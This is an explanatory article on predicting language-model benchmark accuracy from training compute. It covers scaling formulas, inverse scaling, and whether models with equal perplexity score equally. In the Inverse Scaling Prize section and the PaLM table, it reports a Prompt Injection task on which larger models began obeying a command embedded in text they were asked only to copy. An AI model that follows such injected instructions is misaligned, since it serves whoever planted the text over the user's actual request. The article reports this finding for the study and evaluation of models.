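Two-step prediction forecasts the loss and then converts it to a score, and either step can introduce error. A direct fit skips the loss and extrapolates accuracy from training compute. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained 130 models to test whether one simple formula could predict accuracy this way on individual benchmarks. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens.

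### A formula with two constants

Their formula is

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is training compute, Q is accuracy as a fraction, and A and α are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. OpenAI used the same shape for GPT-4's pass rates on selected programming problems, but here it has to describe the score on a whole benchmark.

The formula lets Q fall to zero as compute shrinks, which is wrong for a multiple-choice test, where a guessing model still earns points. For those tests, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

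Q = (accuracy − chance)/(1 − chance)

Apple's researchers measured chance accuracy by averaging the scores of ten tiny models trained with under 10^17 operations. This gave 29% on ARC-Easy and 53% on PIQA, where random guessing between the two options would give 50%.

Suppose Q is 0.5 at some amount of compute and α is 0.2. At that point −log Q is 0.69, and each tenfold increase in compute divides it by 10^0.2, or 1.58. The last column converts Q back into accuracy on a four-choice test, where random guessing scores 25%.

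| Compute | −log Q | Q | Four-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 2.76 | 0.06 | 29.7% |
| 1/100 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 38.1% |
| 1/10 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 73.4% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 81.9% |

The successive gains are 8.4, 11.9, 12.5, 10.9 and 8.5 points, so the curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of −log Q, here 37%, so the S-shape does not reflect a sudden change at any particular size. When Q is tiny, this reduction multiplies Q several times over but adds few points. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost equal to the remaining error, so an already small error falls by about 37%. The curve is steepest in between, at Q = 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever the values of A and α.

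The published constants give exponents from about 0.13 for WebQS, a set of general-knowledge questions, to about 0.37 for GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At 0.37, the same S-curve spans roughly half as many orders of magnitude of compute as in the table, so a developer who tested only a few model sizes could easily mistake it for a jump.

Krajewski and colleagues don't derive the formula from anything more basic, so its success on whole benchmarks is an empirical finding.

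### Separating parameters from tokens

The formula uses compute alone, so it applies only to models with the same number of training tokens per parameter. The main series of runs used about 20, and the others ranged from about 10 to 160. To cover different ratios, Krajewski and colleagues borrowed the form of the Chinchilla law:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula has no constant like the E in the law for loss, because Apple's researchers assume that a model with unlimited resources would answer everything correctly.

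With the paper's constants for ARC-Easy, the first term is 0.31 and the second is 0.16 for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens. The sum is 0.48, which gives Q = 0.62 and an accuracy of 73.1%. Doubling the tokens raises accuracy to 74.8%, while doubling the parameters, which takes about as much extra compute, raises it to 76.4%.

They fitted this version to part of the data and tested it on every run above 6 × 10^21 operations and every run with 160 tokens per parameter. The forecasts missed by 1.8 points on average, or 6.4% of the true score. Another version, for programming tests, adds the number of attempts per problem. Its forecasts missed by 2.8 points on HumanEval.

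The assumption that accuracy can reach 100% is doubtful, since many benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions. Adding a constant to the formula gives Q a ceiling below 1. This cut the forecast error on HellaSwag from 3.0 points to 0.8 and on PIQA from 1.5 to 0.2, with plausible ceilings of 0.91 and 0.90. On WebQS, however, the fitted ceiling was 0.51, which Krajewski and colleagues consider unlikely. None of the models in that fit had come close to the ceiling.

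### Forecasts at up to 6.7 times the compute

To test the two-constant formula, they fitted it to runs with 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table gives the average errors in percentage points and as a share of the true score. The last two columns show the errors for the broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula.

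| Benchmark | Direct fit, points | Direct fit, relative | Broken law, points | Broken law, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.86 | 2.4% | 5.55 | 7.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.68 | 1.3% | 1.55 | 2.9% |
| SciQ | 0.51 | 0.6% | 0.45 | 0.5% |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 1.9% | 0.87 | 1.1% |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 3.7% | 1.73 | 2.2% |
| WinoGrande | 1.19 | 1.6% | 3.63 | 4.9% |
| WebQS | 1.66 | 7.3% | 0.33 | 1.5% |
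| TriviaQA | 2.59 | 6.2% | 4.24 | 10.1% |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 3.5% | 0.43 | 0.6% |
| GSM8K | 5.59 | 9.7% | 8.07 | 13.9% |
| HumanEval | 1.71 | 5.1% | 2.93 | 8.3% |
| LBPP | 1.54 | 13.4% | 0.66 | 6.7% |
| Average | 2.03 | 4.7% | 2.54 | 5.0% |

An average error of two points is good for single benchmarks. In the invented example, a forecast that accuracy would stay at 62.5% would be 9 points too low after a 6.7-fold increase in compute. GSM8K has the largest error in points, while LBPP, a set of programming problems, has the largest relative error because even the best models solved only a small share of them.

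The extrapolation is short compared with the thousandfold one for GPT-4, and the forecasts were retrospective. The errors also depend on how the constants are fitted. When Krajewski and colleagues refitted essentially the same formula with a different procedure, the error on LBPP fell from 1.54 points to 0.70, while the error on GSM8K rose from 5.59 to 6.35. The half-point gap between the two averages is therefore weak evidence that either formula is better.

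They also applied the two-constant formula to the average of ten of the benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and LBPP. The forecasts missed by 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for a typical benchmark among the ten. Averaging would have shrunk independent errors by a factor of about three, so some of the errors probably went in the same direction.

### Broken neural scaling laws

The more flexible formula comes from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. It joins several power laws smoothly, and each change of slope is called a break. With one break, it is

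y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−cf)

Here y is a performance measure, such as the error rate, and x is compute, model size or amount of data. The break is at x = d. Far below it, the long bracket is almost 1, which leaves an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above it, the bracket is approximately (x/d)^(−c), so the exponent becomes c₀ + c. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and a is the value that y approaches as x grows. Each additional break multiplies the formula by another such bracket and adds three constants.

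For a benchmark that starts at chance accuracy, c₀ is zero and the first part of the curve is flat. The table shows the error rate on an invented four-choice test with a = 0, b = 0.75, c = 0.5 and a break at 10^22 operations.

| Compute | Sharp break (f = 0.2) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| 10^22 | 70.0% | 53.0% |
| 10^23 | 23.7% | 22.6% |
| 10^24 | 7.5% | 7.5% |

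A formula of this kind can describe a sudden jump and, with suitable constants, a score that rises and then falls. Caballero and colleagues compared it with four simpler formulas on 20 language tests, using models of a fixed size trained on growing amounts of data. It extrapolated best on 75% of the tests.

It is easier to fit a curve to a jump that has already happened than to predict one. In the first column, a model trained with 10^21 operations has an error rate indistinguishable from 75%, so its score can't be used to estimate where the break is or how steep the curve becomes. Caballero and colleagues had this problem with small transformers trained on four-digit addition. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included models trained on at least 720. They had averaged over a thousand random seeds at each dataset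 size, so an ordinary forecaster would have much noisier data.

The broken law gave the better forecast on six of Apple's twelve benchmarks, and the two-constant formula did on the other six. The broken law has six constants, so it can go wrong in more ways when extrapolated beyond the data. When Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to all their runs, the break on every benchmark fell at more compute than their largest model had used. The extra constants were therefore helping to bend a smooth curve rather than locating an observed change of slope.

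### Direct fits against two-step prediction

Krajewski and colleagues also ran two-step prediction on their models, using the loss on the correct answers as the intermediate measure. They converted this loss to accuracy with either a straight line or a logistic curve.

| Method | Average relative error | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fit | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Broken law | 2.7% | 2.0 |
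| Two-step, straight line | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two-step, logistic curve | 6.4% | 4.7 |

The direct fit's 2.0% here is lower than the 4.7% in the earlier table because the averages cover different benchmarks, with the 4.7% covering all twelve. The paper says the comparison with two-step prediction also averages over all benchmarks, but its figures for the direct fit and the broken law exactly match the means over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The advantage over two-step prediction therefore seems to have been measured only on these five multiple-choice tests, without harder tests such as GSM8K.

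Krajewski and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate over the two steps. They also say that two-step curves often fit the small models better but extrapolate worse. Their averages don't support this second claim. On the data used for fitting, the two-step curves had typical errors of 1.7 and 2.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the direct fit. Accumulated errors may be part of the problem, but some two-step curves evidently had a poor shape even for the data they were fitted to.

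The comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues gave opposite answers. One advantage of two-step prediction is that it can use partly trained models or models from other developers, which are hard to include in a fit to compute alone. But a developer with dozens of finished runs from a single recipe, as Apple had, seems to have little reason to predict the loss first.

### Where the formula applies

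The result comes only from dense transformers of the same design, with no further training to follow instructions. Three quarters of their training text came from the web, 15% was computer code and 10% was worked mathematics. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another series on C4 web text alone, the formula still fitted eight benchmarks well, but the models scored at chance on the code and mathematics tests. The formula's constants therefore depend on the training recipe as well as the benchmark.

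Reliable forecasts also require enough compute in the small runs. Krajewski and colleagues varied the compute cutoff between the runs used for fitting and those held out, and counted a forecast as successful if its relative error was below 10%. Forecasts became unreliable when the cutoff was too low, and the minimum differed by task. Two-step prediction needed a much higher cutoff than the direct fit.

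The most important condition is that the direct fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, or 2 points for LBPP. A cutoff makes statistical sense because scores near chance are too noisy for −log Q. A model with a true accuracy of 26% on 1,000 four-choice questions will score below 25% about one time in four, which makes Q negative and its logarithm undefined. When Q is positive but close to zero, small random errors in Q become large errors in −log Q.

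But this rule also removes the region where jumps begin. If accuracy on a task stayed flat and then rose sharply, the method would fit only the points after the jump, and could produce a smooth curve through them. On GSM8K, the published constants give an accuracy of 5% at about 3 × 10^20 operations and 39% at 6 × 10^21, so only about the last twentyfold of a two-thousandfold range of compute was usable. The experiment gives good evidence that accuracy is predictable once a model has begun to learn a task, but it doesn't test whether the start of that learning is predictable.

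### Forecasts from models near zero

Accuracy can be hard to forecast from runs that all score near chance, as Marin's Delphi models show. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Delphi model trained with less than 10^22 operations solved between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems, while the model trained with 10^23 solved 25.9%. Apple's rule would have discarded all the runs below 10^22. A logistic curve fitted directly to accuracy was 12 points too low even when the fit included the models at 10^22. Two-step prediction based only on the smaller Delphi models forecast almost no improvement.

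Apple's models had passed 25.9% on the same benchmark with less than a tenth of that compute. Their training data contained far more worked mathematics, which is a likely reason. A developer therefore can't assume that two model families will begin to solve a task at the same compute.

Van Adrichem and colleagues got usable numbers from the weak models by giving them help. In their most accurate method on Delphi, a stronger model reads the reference solution, and its scores for each candidate next token are added to those of the weak model with a weight H. At H = 0 the weak model works alone. As H rises, even the smallest models begin to solve problems, and accuracy climbs smoothly. The researchers fitted a single formula to all model sizes and hint levels:

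accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L) × σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃))

σ is the logistic function, L and U are its lower and upper limits, and F is a floor that allows for a flat stretch at the start. To forecast a larger model's ordinary score, they put in its compute and set H to zero. Using only models with up to 10^20 operations, they came within 3 points of the largest model's score, which took a thousand times as much compute.

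That is strong evidence that an apparently flat stretch can contain a usable trend. However, the method needs worked solutions and a stronger model with the same tokenizer. Averaging over several random seeds reduced the typical forecast error to 3.3 points, from 10.2 with one seed per size. The researchers also knew the largest model's score before they made the forecast.

### A neural network in place of a formula

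Lourie, Michael Hu and Cho, who had found predictable trends on only 39% of tasks, doubt that any one formula can describe all benchmarks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, they and two other researchers trained NeuNeu, a network with 19.5 million parameters, to forecast accuracy during a training run.

One of NeuNeu's inputs is the run's history, given as accuracies and the amounts of compute between them. For example, the sequence 0.5, 1, 0.6, 5 means that accuracy was 50%, that it rose to 60% after one more unit of compute, and that NeuNeu should predict it after another five units. The other input is the list of probabilities that the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. NeuNeu outputs a best guess of the future accuracy and a range of likely values.

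The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, taken from Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide testbed. They then tested it on new runs, using the first 20% of each run to predict accuracy over the remaining 80%. Some of these runs differed only in their random seed, but others came from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters or from a 7-billion-parameter model that wasn't a pure transformer.

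Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy. Broken neural scaling laws did no better than the logistic curves overall. NeuNeu's ranges were also realistic, with 77.6% of results falling inside its 80% intervals. In 76.6% of comparisons between two runs, it correctly predicted which would end with the higher accuracy, compared with 63.7% for the logistic curves.

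The researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss, which was an advantage, but not the early scores of the run being forecast, which NeuNeu had. A version of NeuNeu given only those scores and the compute gaps, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement. Much of the gain may therefore come from the run's early scores. They can't be the whole explanation, because an existing network trained on artificial learning curves was also given them and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

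The 66 tasks are less varied than they sound. They appear to be nine benchmarks plus MMLU's 57 subjects, each counted as a separate task, since that count matches the reported averages. On the MMLU subjects, the logistic curves missed by 3.6 points, while always predicting each subject's average score from the training runs would have missed by 3.9. Many of these subjects have only about a hundred questions, and most of the models were too small to improve much on them. This makes the set useful for testing forecasts under noise, but poor for testing whether a formula can follow a large rise in accuracy.

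Apple's experiment covered twelve benchmarks and left out scores near chance, so it doesn't refute the claim that no single formula fits every task. NeuNeu wasn't compared with Apple's formula, so it doesn't refute that formula either. A developer can use Apple's formula before training a large model, whereas NeuNeu needs early results from the model itself, which take a fifth of the training compute to produce. NeuNeu has also been tried only on classification tasks, so it is unclear whether it would work on tests such as GSM8K, where a model has to write its own answer.

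## Tasks on which larger models score worse

On some tests, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. Apple's two-constant formula and the logistic curves that most other forecasters fit can't predict these declines, because they can only rise with compute. Extrapolating a decline is also risky, because several of the best-known declines reversed in larger models.

### TruthfulQA

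*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) was an early case. It tested GPT-3 and several other model families on 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer falsely because of common misconceptions. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A model that is better at predicting human writing is also better at predicting the false things people often write.

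Lin and colleagues selected the questions adversarially against the largest GPT-3 model, so it was bound to score low, which partly explains GPT-3's result. But *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, points out that truthfulness also fell with size in GPT-2, GPT-J and T5.

Accuracy rose with size in the Gopher models. DeepMind used a multiple-choice version of the test, on which guessing earns 22.6%. Hoffmann and colleagues later reported that the largest Gopher model scored 29.5% with no worked examples and 43.7% with ten. The prompt listed the possible answers, whereas the 58% comes from answers the models wrote themselves, so the change of format may explain part of the difference.

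### A contest for declining scores

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) ran a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, to find more such tasks. Contestants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and a chart of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on it. The organizers then ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, to rule out tasks that merely exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

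Reviewers judged how steep and steady the decline was, how many model families showed it, whether the failure was important, new and surprising, and whether the examples represented the task fairly. Paid workers answered a sample of at least 50 examples from each winning task and agreed with the answer key on 98% to 100% of them. Without that check, a contestant could have produced a decline just by reversing the answer key of an easy true-or-false test.

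Of 99 entries, 11 won third prizes of $5,000. None met the standard for a second prize or the grand prize, often because the entry didn't show convincingly that the failure would have serious consequences in real use. The organizers were looking for declines, so the winning entries don't show how common declines are. Lourie and colleagues' sorting of 46 ordinary tasks is a better guide.

### Four proposed causes

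McKenzie and colleagues grouped the winning tasks under four possible causes. One, which they call a strong prior, is that text the model memorized in training outweighs the instructions in the prompt. In an example from the Memo Trap task, the model must complete a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose the usual ending, "fonder".

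Another cause is unwanted imitation of human mistakes. In the Modus Tollens task, the model reads that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must judge whether it follows that John doesn't have a pet. It does, but people often get this kind of argument wrong. Accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near 0% in large ones. The drop is weak evidence of imitation, because the correct answer to every question in the task is "Yes". A small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without reasoning, and a slight shift towards "No" can reduce the score to 0%.

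A task may also contain an easier one that leads to the wrong answer, which McKenzie and colleagues call a distractor task. NeQA inserts "not" into ordinary multiple-choice questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models score near chance. Many larger models, trained with about 10^22 operations or more, score below chance because they associate beagles with dogs and ignore the "not".

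The last cause is worked examples that are correct but misleading. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten worked examples, good bets win and bad bets lose. The test question then describes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which the person happens to win. The expected result is 0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50, or a loss of $46.70, so the bet was a mistake. Small models answer at random, while many larger ones follow the pattern in the examples and label any winning bet as the right decision.

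A model that scores far below 50% on a two-choice test may still have learned something. A model that is right only 10% of the time on NeQA must be telling the options apart, and it would score 90% if it reversed its answers. A score of zero on Modus Tollens doesn't show the same thing, because a model can get it by always choosing the same word.

Scores can also rise before they fall. In the Prompt Injection task, the model must copy or capitalize a sentence that contains a command, without obeying it. Performance improved up to about 10^21 training operations, as models learned to copy, and then worsened as they began to follow the embedded command. A forecaster who had only the smaller models' scores would have predicted further improvement.

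### The same tasks in PaLM and GPT-4

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with over four times as much compute as any model in the contest. An early version of the paper used modified prompts, but the final results use the contest's exact prompts and scoring.

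| Task | What the model must do | Proposed cause | Trend in PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Strong prior | Down, then up |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous phrase a new ending | Strong prior | Down, then up |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | Down |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | Strong prior | Down |
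| Modus Tollens | Recognize a valid argument | Unwanted imitation | Down, then up |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Distractor task | Down |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor task | Down, then up |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | Down, then up |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | Down |
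| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading examples | Down, then up |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after repetitive examples | Misleading examples | Up |

On six tasks, scores fell and then rose as model size increased, a pattern Wei and colleagues call U-shaped scaling. Scores kept falling on four other tasks and rose throughout on Repetitive Algebra. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, NeQA and Modus Tollens, the upturn was so small that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues compared only four models, so an upturn may depend on a single result.

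GPT-4 produced a much larger reversal. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues also report good GPT-4 results on Into the Unknown, where PaLM's performance was still declining with size. On Memo Trap, however, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. GPT-4's size and training data aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether scale alone caused the reversals.

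Extrapolating a decline in accuracy to larger models can be as unreliable as extrapolating a rise. On Hindsight Neglect, a forecaster who extended the trend from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have wrongly expected GPT-4 to do even worse.

Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distractor, medium-sized ones can do only the distractor, and large ones can ignore it. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't be used to calculate the model size at which scores will start to rise. The four proposed causes don't help much with that either. In PaLM, scores turned upward on two of the four strong-prior tasks and two of the four distractor tasks.

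The prompt affected the trends too. Scores had kept falling with size on four tasks. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the trend became U-shaped on three of these tasks and flat on the fourth, Redefine. When the example also spelled out the reasoning, scores on four tasks rose steadily with size, and accuracy on Modus Tollens was close to 100% at every size. But these examples showed the model how to avoid the trap, and most users wouldn't include one. And in the contest, examples lowered the Sig Figs score of every model tested with them.

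### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Gains on some questions can offset declines on others, and *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Wu and Lo, proposes this as an explanation for sudden jumps. They tested 56 models on MMLU and several BIG-Bench tasks, scoring each question as

score = −(1 − p)²

where p is the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options. A perfect answer scores 0, and an even spread over four options scores −0.56. They identified by eye the amount of compute at which accuracy takes off, about 3 × 10^22 operations for MMLU. They then ranked the questions by the average score of all the models below that threshold and divided them into groups.

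As models grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. A hypothetical test with half easy and half hard questions shows how these trends could produce a jump in the overall score. The table gives the average value of p.

| Model, from small to large | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
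| 2 | 35% | 15% | 25% |
| 3 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 50% | 24% | 37% |
| 6 | 75% | 45% | 60% |

The total score stays at chance for the first four models, although scores on both groups of questions are changing. It rises sharply when scores on the easy questions stop falling and both groups improve together.

Wu and Lo attribute the early decline on hard questions to distractors. Their example is an MMLU question about where heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave the correct option an average probability of 0.18 and the option that would be right without the negation 0.29. They also gave another wrong option 0.29, so the example isn't clear evidence that they overlooked the negation.

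Sorting questions by the same models' scores may also create some of the pattern. As very small models become more confident, they may come to favor certain options without knowing more about the subject, and some of those options will happen to be right. The sorting would put those questions in the easy group and the ones where the favored option is wrong in the hard group, so the groups' scores would diverge even if the questions were equally difficult. One question in MMLU's easiest group asks roughly how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would call easy. Wu and Lo also found no such pattern on ARC or HellaSwag, where scores improve steadily with scale.

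The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method splits the questions into three groups by difficulty and uses only models below the threshold. It fits a fifth-degree polynomial to the easy group's scores and a parabola to the hard group's, extends both curves, averages them and converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, it predicted a steep rise where an ordinary sigmoid fit did not. On BIG-Bench arithmetic, it captured the acceleration better than the sigmoid.

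Wu and Lo show these forecasts only as charts and don't report a numerical measure of error. The forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Higher-degree polynomials extrapolated badly, and on MMLU the fifth-degree version failed when the compute cutoff was about a third lower. A parabola that falls and levels off has to rise again, so part of the predicted upturn is built into the method. To locate the threshold, Wu and Lo also needed the larger models' results, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

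### When more training data lowers scores

Scores can fall with more training text as well as with more parameters. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic models at 15 points during training, up to 400 billion tokens. On Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression, models of every size got worse as training went on. On Resisting Correction, the largest model's trend reversed more than once during a single training run.

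Contestants designed those tasks to expose failures, but in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a decline on ordinary benchmarks. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more training text always helped. Afterwards, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following. It performed about as well as a model trained on half as much text.

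Springer and colleagues argue that longer training makes a model more sensitive to later changes in its parameters. When they added random noise to the parameters of small models, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Suppose a model's perplexity is 30, 26, 24 and 23 at four successive points in training, and the same amount of noise raises it by 1, 2, 4 and 7. The perplexity with noise is then 31, 28, 28 and 30, so it eventually gets worse even though the model without noise keeps improving.

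Springer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the OLMo-1B comparison. The checkpoints came from one run in which the learning rate, the size of the training steps, gradually decreased, so the later checkpoint had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. To separate the two effects, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer training still increased the damage from fine-tuning.

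The decline did not appear in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens and given the same fine-tuning and tests. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,300 to 3,000 for the OLMo-1B checkpoints, so the decline might appear with more training. Smaller steps during fine-tuning can delay or prevent it, but the model sometimes learns the new task less well.

In a follow-up, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute more of the decline to the learning rate. They argue that lowering it late in training leaves the model at a point where small parameter changes raise the loss steeply. They also fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters each, using different step sizes. Among models that had learned the fine-tuning data equally well, those fine-tuned with smaller steps kept more of their general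 abilities. If they are right, developers may be able to avoid the decline by changing the training settings instead of using less text. The experiments by Springer and colleagues suggest that training duration matters too, since every run ended at the same learning rate. However, longer runs also spent more steps at low rates.

### Declines in models of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find cases where a larger model does worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares smaller and larger open-weight models on questions about images. The larger model did worse in a minority of comparisons, especially on visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images and some science subjects. The researchers then retested 375 of these cases with prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning. The median net loss fell from 8 to 0, and the larger model did better in 101 cases, but 96 still had a net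 loss of at least 5. Some improvement was likely on any retest, because the researchers had picked cases in which the larger model did badly the first time.

Accuracy can fall as models get larger, and it can also fall when the same model writes more before answering. These are different effects, but Hakim (2026) connects them in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five ordinary benchmarks, including GSM8K and BoolQ. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. The average gap on these problems was 28 percentage points, but that figure is inflated because Hakim selected them for small models doing better. The larger models did better on 48% of all problems.

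Hakim attributes the failures to long-winded answers and retested seven models on the 115 problems with a strict word limit. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 points, from 40% to about 66%, while the small models' fell by 3. This is good evidence that the large models could solve many of the problems, but weaker evidence that long answers caused the failures. The problems were selected because the large models had done poorly on them. The models always gave their most probable output, so repeating the original prompt would mostly have reproduced the same mistakes, but any new prompt could have corrected some of them by chance. Applying the word limit to the other 1,370 problems as well would have helped separate the effect of shorter answers from the effect of this selection.

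The length limit didn't narrow the gap between large and small models on BoolQ, where the model has to combine information from a passage. Both groups lost accuracy when they had to give only the final answer.

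## Whether models with equal perplexity score equally

Two-step prediction assumes that models with the same loss will do about equally well on a benchmark, whatever their size and however long they trained. Du and colleagues found that this held for three model sizes trained on the same text. It is less clear whether it holds for models that differ in design, training data or training after the text-prediction stage. The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for agreed limits on how capable AI may become.

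### Evidence that scores follow loss

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models from many developers on 12 benchmarks and measured how well each model compressed text. A model that predicts text better also compresses it better, because a compression program can store a token to which the model gives probability p in about −log₂ p bits. The researchers used recent text, which the models were unlikely to have trained on, and matched it to each ability: web pages for knowledge, code for programming, and scientific papers for mathematics. In each area, the average benchmark score rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

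Even with a correlation that strong, models with equal loss can score differently. Suppose the models' average scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. With a correlation of −0.95, scores would scatter around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and two models with equal loss would typically differ by about 5 points. That difference is small compared with the gap between the best and worst of 31 models, but large for a developer choosing between two good ones.

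A more controlled test comes from Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on a single corpus in three ways: one pass through fresh text, several passes through the same text, or a mixture of fresh text and paraphrases written by another model. To predict the loss, they extended the Chinchilla formula:

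L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ is the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. Each repeated or paraphrased token counts as η fresh tokens, where η is normally between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, a model trained on 2 billion fresh and 2 billion repeated tokens reaches the same loss as one trained on 3 billion fresh tokens.

Qin and colleagues found that models with lower loss did better on benchmarks, and that on each task, models trained in all three ways fell on a single curve. The curves could have differed, because some of the paraphrases turned documents into questions or FAQs, which could have raised scores on question-answering tests without a matching fall in loss. But every model had the same architecture and drew on the same corpus, so the experiment is weak evidence about models from different developers.

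### From one loss to another

Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, relate a model's loss on its own kind of training text to its loss on other text, including benchmark answers. Their formula is a shifted power law:

L_test = E_test + K(L_train − E_train)^κ

E_train and E_test are the lowest losses that models trained on this data can approach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted constants. If both excess losses are power laws in training compute C, so that L_train − E_train = A₀/C^a and L_test − E_test = A₁/C^b, then eliminating C gives a formula of this form with κ = b/a and K = A₁/A₀^κ.

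Suppose E_test is 0.5, K is 1 and κ is 1.2. A model whose training loss is 0.4 above its floor then has a test loss of 0.83, and reducing that gap to 0.2 lowers the test loss to 0.64. Brandfonbrener and colleagues report that such predictions remained accurate at 20 times the largest compute budget used in the fit.

The formula predicts only the loss on a benchmark's answers. A forecaster still has to convert that loss into accuracy, which is difficult because of the wrong options and the steepness of the curve, as described earlier.

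Equal loss on one text implies equal loss on another only if the two models also have the same K, κ and floors. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) investigated what changes these values and found that training data mattered most by far. Model size, optimizer settings and even architecture had little effect, although the comparison included both transformers and Mamba, which carries information forward in a compact running state instead of attending to earlier tokens.

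In the example above, changing K from 1 to 1.5 raises the test loss from 0.83 to 1.00 at the same training loss, which lowers the typical probability of a correct answer token from 43% to 37%. Two developers with different data could easily see a gap like this, and the choice of validation text could even reverse which model looks better, as Lourie and colleagues showed with C4 and code.

This explains why Qin and colleagues got a single curve per task. Their three methods changed how often the models saw the text and in what form, but the information came from the same corpus.

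### Differences that appear after further training

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at a range of sizes, then fine-tuned the models and tested them on language tasks. Some architectures that did well on perplexity did comparatively badly after fine-tuning, and the best architecture changed with size.

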